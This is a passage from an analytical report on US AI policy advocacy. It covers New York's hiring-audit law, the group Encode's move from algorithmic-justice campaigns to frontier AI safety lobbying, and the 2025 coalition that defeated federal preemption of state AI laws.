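New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Some harms groups were unhappy with the law before it took effect. Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT told *The New York Times* that the city had watered it down.

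For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The paper does not conclude that the rest broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might have no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it, and outsiders can't tell which.

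*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 people who worked with New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law also doesn't forbid employers from using a tool that does badly in its audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

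Illinois avoided some of these mistakes. Its law covers developers based on their revenue and computing power, so they can't easily pretend to be exempt, and the auditor has a legal right to the necessary documents. A developer that breaks its own framework can also face a penalty, whereas a New York employer can publish a bad result and carry on. But the New York law also had a clause on auditors' independence, and most of its failures concerned who had to be audited and whether officials checked. The Illinois attorney general will receive a redacted report written by someone the developer chose, and SB 315 doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's work the way the researchers in Gujarat did.

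## Encode as a bridge between the two camps

Encode began as a campaign against algorithms in criminal justice and went on to lobby for the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Because it has worked on both agendas, it is an obvious candidate for a bridging organization, a group that both camps trust enough to bring them together.

### From bail to frontier models

Sneha Revanur founded the group as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15. She aimed to defeat Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic estimates of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Voters rejected it that November by 13 percentage points. Encode Justice said on its old homepage that it had helped defeat the measure alongside other advocacy groups, though it's hard to tell how much a new student group contributed to a statewide result.

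For the next two years, Encode's work closely resembled that of a harms-focused group. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, Encode called algorithms "tools of oppression" and supported a national ban on facial recognition. In September 2021, it joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement in a week of action against facial recognition in schools. Encode also says it contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle.

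In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, Revanur described how she changed her mind. In 2020 she thought the main danger was that people would hand decisions to AI that wasn't good enough to make them. Friends tried and failed to persuade her to worry about more capable systems. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using it every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated the technology.

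Her old and new fears both involve people giving AI too much authority, but they call for different rules. Lawmakers can respond to a court's reliance on bad software by having the software tested for bias or forbidding courts to use it. If a model is too capable to control, they have to regulate its developer, preferably before the model is released.

By October 2023 Revanur's group, Encode Justice, was arguing that nobody had to choose between the two camps' concerns. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked congressional leaders for a federal agency to license general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would check for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that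 it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The two groups wrote that "AI governance is not zero-sum". A few months later Revanur discussed "the illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety" on the FLI podcast episode *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024).

Revanur's argument works well for licensing, because one agency with broad powers could ask about both bias and bioweapons. But Congress never created such an agency, and the state frontier laws that Encode later helped pass cover only catastrophic risk. Advocates' time and money can also be zero-sum, even if regulation isn't. In The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, Okezue Bell, who ran another youth group, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy agreed with Revanur that Congress could address both kinds of risk. But they also said, without giving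 figures, that funders of existential risk research were drawing money away from ethics groups.

### The AI 2030 platform

In May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, Encode Justice published *AI 2030*, a platform of 22 demands under five headings for world leaders to enact by 2030. Its five main authors, including Revanur and Gandhi, were all 22 or younger.

| Subject | Number of demands | Examples |
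|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 9 | Label AI-generated content, limit pornographic deepfakes, let people opt out of chatbots |
| Rights and freedoms | 4 | Require independent bias audits, give people redress when AI violates their rights |
| Jobs and the economy | 3 | Create a global retraining fund |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | Ban fully autonomous offensive weapons by treaty |
| International cooperation | 4 | Create a global authority for foundation models, make negligent developers liable |

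Only three of the 22 demands deal directly with the dangers of the most capable models, but they include the most ambitious one, which is to create a global authority. The authority would set safety standards, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities and track large shipments of computing hardware. Revanur admitted to Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that it would take years to create.

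The signers came from both camps. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo are known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell had criticized the 2023 pause letter for ignoring present harms, and Maya Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Wiley's signature is the best evidence that a major civil rights leader was comfortable with Encode's combined agenda.

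The document was easy to sign, though, because Revanur and colleagues didn't rank their demands or say which they would drop in a negotiation. A civil rights leader could sign for the bias audits and a safety researcher for the global authority. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, praised the document's focus on "inclusivity and safety" in the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*.

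### How Encode brings groups together

Because its members were young, Encode could claim a right to speak that didn't depend on belonging to either camp. Revanur told the South China Morning Post that hers was "the generation that's actually going to inherit the impacts" of AI. A 19-year-old can worry about deepfakes of her classmates and about the state of the world in 2050 without seeming to take sides in an academic dispute. *AI 2030* said that Encode's thousand members represented "millions of young people across the globe". By 2026 Revanur thought it was almost impossible to make that kind of claim honestly, because people's views on AI are too varied and often half formed.

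Local chapters also linked Encode Justice to the harms side. At its height the organization had more than 50 chapters, which chose many of their own campaigns. Three joined the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups allied with the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The leader of the North Carolina chapter told EFF that the chapter's members had lobbied the town of Cary to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. The chapters and EFF could work together on policing even though EFF objected to SB 1047, the frontier model bill that Encode co-sponsored.

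Revanur says Encode moved away from this structure because it was hard to turn unpaid students' enthusiasm into political results. It now recruits people and organizations that already have a stake in AI policy. Her examples include mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, singers and actors who fear voice cloning, and conservatives who think AI companies are gambling with "the human spirit". She would rather let them tell their own stories than speak for them.

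Adam Billen, one of Encode's two executive directors, runs monthly calls that Revanur says reach hundreds of allies. When an ally objects to a line in a bill, Encode's staff call to explain it. Revanur finds that people who trust Encode tend to argue less about wording. In the Advocacy Coalition Framework, allies save time on negotiation because they share policy core beliefs. Personal trust seems to save Encode and its allies some of that time even when they don't share those beliefs.

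Allies also ask Encode for support, and it doesn't always agree. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, checks child-safety bills for threats to free speech before Encode backs them. Revanur calls these limits "bright lines" and says they keep the coalition from diluting what Encode wants. On frontier AI, she usually takes something a few companies already do voluntarily and tries to make it compulsory for all of them. She suspects SB 1047 required too much too soon.

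Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, which gave both groups a place in the negotiations. Encode is now pressing California and New York to hire enough experts to enforce their laws.

Public records support much of Revanur's account, but not all of it. She says Encode organized unions and Hollywood actors behind SB 1047. Several unions, including SAG-AFTRA, did support the bill, but the committee lists and published letters don't show who recruited them. She also says she doesn't put words in people's mouths, which fits the parents' testimony better than the joint letters. For example, the letter on SB 53 that Encode and child-safety groups sent to Governor Newsom reused several paragraphs from an earlier letter by Secure AI Project and its allies.

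She also gives Encode much of the credit for SB 53's coverage of models that companies use only internally. The final law covers them, but legislators replaced published risk assessments with confidential summaries for the state. Encode may well have kept the provision from being weakened further.

### Staff and money

Encode had dropped "Justice" from its name by early 2025. It registered to lobby Congress that March, describing its work as advocacy for "commonsense, bipartisan" AI policy. In its report for April through June, filed with the U.S. Senate (2025), it declared $50,000 in lobbying expenses. Two staff members lobbied on the preemption of state AI laws, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the annual defense bill. Their work on the defense bill covered military research into AI reliability and reducing the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Encode did not mention discrimination or police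 surveillance in the filing.

Encode later also hired outside lobbyists. Congress.wiki, which compiles federal filings, lists $90,000 for one firm, theGROUP DC, over three reports. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, counted three full-time employees in October 2025, when Revanur was still a student. By the following summer, Encode listed ten people on its team, including two who had come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode had grown as a lobbying organization while moving away from its volunteer network.

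Encode's donors changed too. InfluenceWatch lists Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations among its early supporters. The last two have little obvious connection with frontier AI. Encode's *Donate* page now names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, along with the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and a fund for young people working on responsible technology. The page still lists America's Promise Alliance and We Are Family, but not Omidyar.

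Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees, and says it has received some from staff at every one of them. The donation page gives no amounts, so Encode's budget is hard to estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) discloses one grant, of $250,000 for general support.

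The dates mostly count against the idea that safety donors bought Encode's new agenda. FLI published the grant in February 2025, more than a year after its joint letter with Encode Justice and a year after Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. In June 2024, Quach still described the group as funded by organizations connected to Omidyar's founder and others. Earlier gifts from safety donors could have gone unannounced, and a small nonprofit may also change direction because it expects money. But it is more likely that Revanur changed her mind first, and that the new donors helped Encode hire people to pursue the part of its agenda they cared about most.

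### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early 2025 Encode filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. It also helped lead a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally that August, while legislators were negotiating over SB 53. Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena.

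OpenAI asked whether Musk had been involved in founding Encode and requested any communications with him or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to a report quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that, according to Calvin, OpenAI also demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. The questions about Musk were clearly relevant to a lawsuit against him, but it is much harder to see why the company needed private messages about a state bill.

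The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but Calvin held back many of the details until October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. He then accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation and that Encode's support for Musk, along with funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused to hand over any documents, since Musk didn't fund it, and that OpenAI hadn't responded. The closest public link between Musk and Encode is a remote one through FLI, an Encode donor that received money from Musk's foundation in 2021.

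OpenAI had also served the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organization the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Such demands are especially awkward for an organization that brings others together. Revanur recalled worrying that Encode's texts and its conversations with legislators might leak, and potential allies might reasonably have worried about that too.

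There is little sign that the dispute raised Encode's standing with harms-focused groups, even though many of them think the safety camp is too close to the industry. The supporters Goldman quotes come mainly from the AI world, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

Revanur was conciliatory afterward. She wrote that it was reasonable for OpenAI to worry about collusion and that people criticized the company disproportionately. When Qureshi, her interviewer at 80,000 Hours, suggested that this looked like appeasement, she answered that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. She says relations have since improved. In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315, including its audits. Revanur doesn't claim Encode was the main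 reason, and also credits pressure from OpenAI's employees and the failure of the company's earlier tactics.

### Whether Encode changed sides

Encode can be seen as a bridge between the camps because it has worked both against deepfake pornography and for frontier safety laws. It also signed the June 2025 whistleblower letter alongside the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Revanur says it looks for political candidates who take both catastrophic risk and problems such as job losses seriously. But Encode has also stopped some of its earlier work, which supports the view that it simply moved from one camp to the other.

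In an interview that Encode reposted, Revanur and Billen described *AI 2030* to Quach as partly a to-do list for their own organization. The eight "recent wins" on Encode's homepage in the summer of 2026 show which parts of the list it had pursued successfully.

| Encode's listed win | Main subject | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Safety camp |
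| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Safety camp |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | Safety camp |
| Defense bill, fiscal year 2025 | Human control of nuclear launches | Safety camp |
| Defense spending bill, fiscal year 2026 | Research on reliable and interpretable AI | Safety camp |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent | Harms camp |
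| Changes to OpenAI's restructuring | Control of a powerful company | Both |
| Defeat of the 2025 moratorium | State AI laws of every kind | Both |

None of the eight wins listed on Encode's homepage is about bias in hiring, credit or criminal justice, the subjects of the platform's demands for audits and redress. The mission statement there mentions bioweapons, harm to children, lost liberty and loss of human control, but not discrimination. Encode's lobbying report for spring 2025 also leaves out bias, although Encode was free to lobby for laws it was unlikely to get. The report is better evidence of Encode's priorities than the list of wins, which leaves out failed campaigns, because few advocates could have passed a federal bias law that year.

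Encode still works on deepfake pornography and dangerous chatbots, which worry conservative parents as well as progressive ones. By contrast, Jacobson and colleagues found that bills tended to lose Republican support once they touched on race. Dropping its work on discrimination may therefore have made it easier for Encode to work with conservatives but harder to work with civil rights organizations. Revanur says her unusual allies have "banded together for the cause of AI safety", though some of them would probably describe it differently.

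This evidence suggests that Encode moved into the safety camp, and that most of its alliances outside that camp are with unions, performers, child-safety groups and conservatives. It lacks a similar alliance with the organizations it most resembled in 2020. The public lists of supporters for SB 1047 and SB 53 include neither the ACLU nor the Leadership Conference, even though Encode sponsored both bills, had worked with one of the two groups and had won the support of the other's president.

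### Other connecting groups

Economic Security Project connects the camps while keeping its own cause, because the public computing cluster in SB 1047 and SB 53 suited its existing campaign against concentrated economic power. Design It For Us, a youth group that began with online safety, signed *AI 2030* and then published its own AI platform, which it called "complementary" in The Up and Up's *First look*. Encode's Revanur belonged to its core team, and the two groups later led the SB 53 letter to Newsom together. Common Sense Media, the largest of these groups in child safety, supported SB 53, but EPIC and other child-safety advocates opposed its 2026 ballot measure with OpenAI. Encode also reconciled with OpenAI, but it didn't ask its allies to support a law the two had written together.

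## The 2025 campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws

Encode had little visible help from national civil rights organizations on its California bills, but in 2025 it joined several of them in opposing federal efforts to block state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to stop states from enforcing these laws. Both attempts failed, and President Trump then pursued much the same goal by executive order. Opposing these plans brought together more harms-focused and safety-focused groups than any single AI bill had.

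### How the moratorium failed

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked it to override state AI laws in some form. TechNet, a trade association, suggested a narrower moratorium covering only state laws on developing frontier models.

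House Republicans went further than most of these companies had asked. They put a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local AI law into Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and offered no federal rules in exchange. The House passed the package on May 22 by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

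Senate rules require each provision of a budget bill to affect the budget, so in June Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding. States that kept enforcing AI laws would get none of a new $500 million for BEAD, a federal program that extends internet access to underserved areas. The Senate's parliamentarian, who judges whether provisions belong in a budget bill, allowed the provision. Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and a former Senate aide, told Obsolete the ruling shocked him. After the parliamentarian reopened the question, Republicans clarified the text. A state that took any of the new money would also risk its share of the $42.5 billion already in the program.

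Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so opponents of the ban needed only four Republican votes to remove it if all 47 Democrats joined them. In late June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to take out the ban. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that senators from both parties were also discussing an amendment to remove it.

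On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written to stop AI voice cloning burdens them by design. That night LawAI, the legal research institute, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

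The next day, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* She withdrew from the deal that night. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her explanation that the text could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision.

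The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The package then passed 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, and Trump signed it on July 4.

The victory was closer than the lopsided vote suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the ban, says Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite the party. He calls it "a really close win" for the ban's opponents. A supporter has an obvious reason to describe the loss as close, but Chilson's account would explain why Cruz voted against his own proposal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the ban, accepts Chilson's account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

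### The argument about a patchwork

Supporters of the moratorium said that without it, companies would face a patchwork of conflicting state laws. More than 1,000 AI bills were before state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). A large company could hire lawyers to track them, but a startup might not be able to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a patchwork "would probably be a real mess and very difficult to offer services under". Supporters also argued that AI is a matter for Congress because it crosses state borders, and that complicated rules would help China catch up. They said a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

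The number of bills overstates the problem because most bills fail. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures reported by S&P Global. That increase gave supporters of the federal ban some reason to expect the patchwork of state laws to grow.

Opponents answered that state laws differ but rarely conflict. Obsolete asked supporters to name AI laws that require companies to do mutually exclusive things. Chilson pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no example of a company that had to break one state's law to obey another's. Colorado's AI law, which requires companies to keep hiring data to show that they didn't discriminate, doesn't conflict with the right to have personal data deleted under California's privacy law, because California lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep.

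This is a good answer to the claim that state laws conflict, but only a partial answer to the complaint about cost, because a small company has to work out which of the 57 definitions apply to it even if the laws never contradict each other. Companies often deal with differences between state laws by following the strictest rule everywhere, which lets a few large states influence the whole country. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, objected to this influence. He told the Associated Press that AI needed "one set of rules, not 50", and accused California and New York of handing the future to China.

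The moratorium would have hurt both safety groups and civil rights groups, but a single strong state law is worth more to a safety group. A frontier AI law in a large state such as California can change how a developer treats a model that people use everywhere. A law on hiring software mostly protects applicants in one state, so civil rights groups need many more states to act.

Opponents had a better argument, which was that no federal law would replace the state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but warned that the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Even Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of the moratorium in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing". Blackburn pointed out that Congress had not passed laws to keep children safe or protect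 copyright, but states had.

The Senate version might not have ended the patchwork of state AI laws, because states could turn down the money. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. The states with the most ambitious AI laws therefore had the least reason to accept it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warned that the compromise might also lead to extensive litigation and a different kind of patchwork, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Judges would have had to decide whether each law was an undue burden.

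### Four sign-on letters

Four letters from advocacy groups show how the two camps cooperated. Each had a different mixture of signers and made a somewhat different argument.

The progressive campaign group Demand Progress organized the first letter, dated May 19 and titled *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. The 141 signers wrote mainly about harms that had already happened, such as biased health care decisions, sexual conversations between chatbots and children, and pornographic deepfakes. But they also included the fears of both camps in one sentence, warning that without state laws, abuses of AI could range from unfair rents to civil rights violations and "even to large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

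That sentence let each camp object to the ban without accepting the other's view of which danger matters most. But the safety groups that signed were joining what was mainly a harms-side letter. Apart from that sentence and a passing mention of "unpredictable safety risks", the text dealt almost entirely with the harms groups' concerns.

The signers also wrote that "there are some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other", but that they were united on this one. They were referring to the rest of the budget package, not to AI risk. The wording made it easy for groups with different politics to join, since signing committed them to a position on only one provision.

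The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights organized a letter to senators in June, after Cruz tied the ban to broadband money. Its 60 signers focused mainly on discrimination. They warned that the ban could stop Colorado, Washington and Virginia from enforcing rules on the testing or accuracy of facial recognition. They noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. They also objected to using internet access as leverage, and two of the signers work mainly on broadband. They didn't mention weapons or loss of control, and none of the five main safety groups signed. It is unclear whether the Leadership Conference invited any of them.

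The third letter, dated June 30, responded to the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. Common Sense Media, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Young People's Alliance led it, and more than 130 organizations and individuals signed. The signers argued that the new exemptions would fail to protect children and artists, citing Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example, and warned that a five-year ban could become permanent. Although two safety groups helped lead the letter, it didn't mention catastrophic risk. It didn't mention discrimination either. The organizers addressed the letter to the whole Senate but chose arguments that especially suited Blackburn.

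That choice attracted conservative groups. The Center for Arizona Policy, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation signed alongside the NAACP and Greenpeace USA. FLI signed this letter but not the other three.

In November, Demand Progress organized another letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), this time against adding preemption to the annual defense bill. It reuses most of the May text, including the sentence about civil rights and biological weapons, but omits the admission of disagreement and adds a complaint that Congress was trying to slip through an idea it had already rejected. The letter had about 250 signers, over 100 more than in May. Many of the new signers were parents' groups, and some were local groups opposed to data centers or nuclear power. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, also joined,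 as did the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates a cautious approach to the technology.

The table shows which of the twelve main organizations in the two camps signed each letter.

| Organization | May 19 (Demand Progress) | June (Leadership Conference) | June 30 (Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI, Young People's Alliance) | November 19 (Demand Progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms-focused** | | | | |
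| ACLU | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | No | Yes |
| CDT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DAIR | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EPIC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Safety-focused** | | | | |
| ARI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Encode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes | No |
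| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No | No | No | No |
| Secure AI Project | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **4** | **7** |

Three of the four letters had signers from both camps, but the harms groups signed much more often. The seven harms groups signed 16 times out of a possible 28, compared with 6 out of 20 for the five safety groups. Encode and ARI provided five of those six signatures. Both already worked on present harms, so the alliance depended on the safety groups that were already closest to the other camp. Few safety groups without such a history seem to have joined even sign-on letters.

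DAIR and Encode signed both of Demand Progress's letters, even though DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, had been one of the safety camp's sharpest critics in 2023. But DAIR and FLI, which had disagreed over the pause letter, never signed the same letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and FLI, which had disagreed about SB 1047, also opposed the moratorium in separate letters. EFF signed the Leadership Conference's letter, and FLI signed the June 30 letter.

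None of the twelve organizations signed all four letters, but a few others did, including Demand Progress, the digital rights group Access Now and Economic Security Project Action. Economic Security Project Action was one of the few signers of the Leadership Conference's letter with close ties to AI safety groups. Its California affiliate had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

An empty cell is poor evidence of a group's position. FLI lobbied against the moratorium in June without having signed the May letter. ARI helped lead the June 30 letter, so its absence in November does little to show that it had come to favor preemption. The ACLU signed only the letter led by the Leadership Conference, perhaps because it preferred to work through a civil rights coalition. There is no comparable evidence for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Secure AI Project, which may have lobbied privately or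 been busy with other bills.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that a much broader coalition had formed in support of regulation. She adds that "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want", but that deciding what they do want is harder.

### Who persuaded the Senate

State officials also wrote letters opposing the ban. Forty attorneys general, from both parties, warned that it would destroy reasonable efforts to prevent known harms. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop it. The group consisted of 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent.

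On June 27, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the ban. They supported the rest of Trump's package, so senators couldn't easily dismiss them as his opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the governors as writing that people would be at risk until there were "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness", a phrase that either AI harms groups or AI safety groups could have written.

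Some Republicans had recently passed laws they didn't want to lose. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Woolf that the ban would undo a law protecting children (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Her legislature had just finished its session and couldn't respond until it met again in two years.

Since nearly all Democrats already opposed the ban, Republican senators decided the outcome, and most accounts mainly credit conservatives for the ban's defeat. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors and state legislators, the Heritage Foundation and conservative activists. Davis says he texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium, called Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" the deciding factor.

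Mowshowitz goes further, writing that all the important opposition came from Republicans and that almost nobody mentioned catastrophic risk aloud. He is right that children, artists and distrust of technology companies dominated the public argument, but he exaggerates slightly. Greene said she wouldn't vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", and the May letter mentioned biological weapons.

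Advocacy groups see their own role as larger. In The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. His organization signed three of the four letters. Bannon's allies say he changed Blackburn's mind. No public evidence shows which of the calls to her office that Monday mattered.

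Demand Progress published its first letter three days before the House vote, and the House passed the ban anyway. Greene's surprise suggests that the objections hadn't reached every Republican who might have shared them. The advocates did better in the Senate, where they had more time and could put forward people Republicans listened to.

Encode and ARI, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, helped organize the 260 legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Encode and ARI also campaigned against the compromise after LawAI found the weakness in its exemptions. Governors and podcasters could tell Blackburn the deal was unpopular, but LawAI gave her a specific reason to think it wouldn't do what she wanted. Transformer suggests that without Encode, ARI, LawAI and others, she might not have changed her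 mind.

The harms groups' influence is harder to trace. Cantwell's staff on the Commerce Committee circulated quotations from the Leadership Conference and CDT alongside those from governors and the Heritage Foundation. This probably helped keep Democrats united, but they were likely to oppose the ban anyway. There is no sign that the argument about discrimination persuaded any Republican senator.

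Transformer calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn was willing to accept a ban that exempted child-safety and likeness laws. Transformer argues that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. This was a realistic alternative, since TechNet had suggested something similar.

Nobody can test the bet, but Blackburn's behavior supports it. Her compromise gave no specific protection to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, so her reversal wasn't a victory for civil rights arguments either. AI harms groups and AI safety groups may well have made the difference in a close contest, but if so, they did it by helping to defend laws on children and artists that Blackburn, a Republican, already valued.

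### The defense bill

Cruz and Representative Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again that fall, seeking to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported the effort. On November 19, the day of Demand Progress's second letter, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked.

State officials objected again. On November 25, the National Association of Attorneys General published a letter from 36 state attorneys general, led by those of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah (NAAG, 2025). The signers described scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with chatbots, and asked Congress to work with the states on rules.

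House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders the next day. Their letter, released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), mentioned automated systems that "entrench bias" and praised SB 53 as a "common-sense framework". The signers included Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, who had both opposed SB 1047 the year before. SB 53 was a milder bill, but they were also now facing a proposed federal ban that threatened state AI laws generally. In 2024, California's Democrats in Congress could criticize one state bill without attacking all the others. A political consultant had told Obsolete in June that such a sweeping ban would make it harder for national Democrats to oppose any state's AI bill.

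On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for others, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, populist conservatives, safety advocates and the left, which had held together through both contests. Less is known about this defeat than about the first, because there was no floor vote and no single senator's change of mind explains it. The text of a federal standard might have divided the coalition, but Scalise and Cruz again proposed preemption without a meaningful standard.

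### The December executive order

Trump signed his order on December 11. A president can't repeal state laws, so he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. According to the text in White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave them several instructions:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
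- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose leftover BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider denying discretionary grants to states that enforced such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
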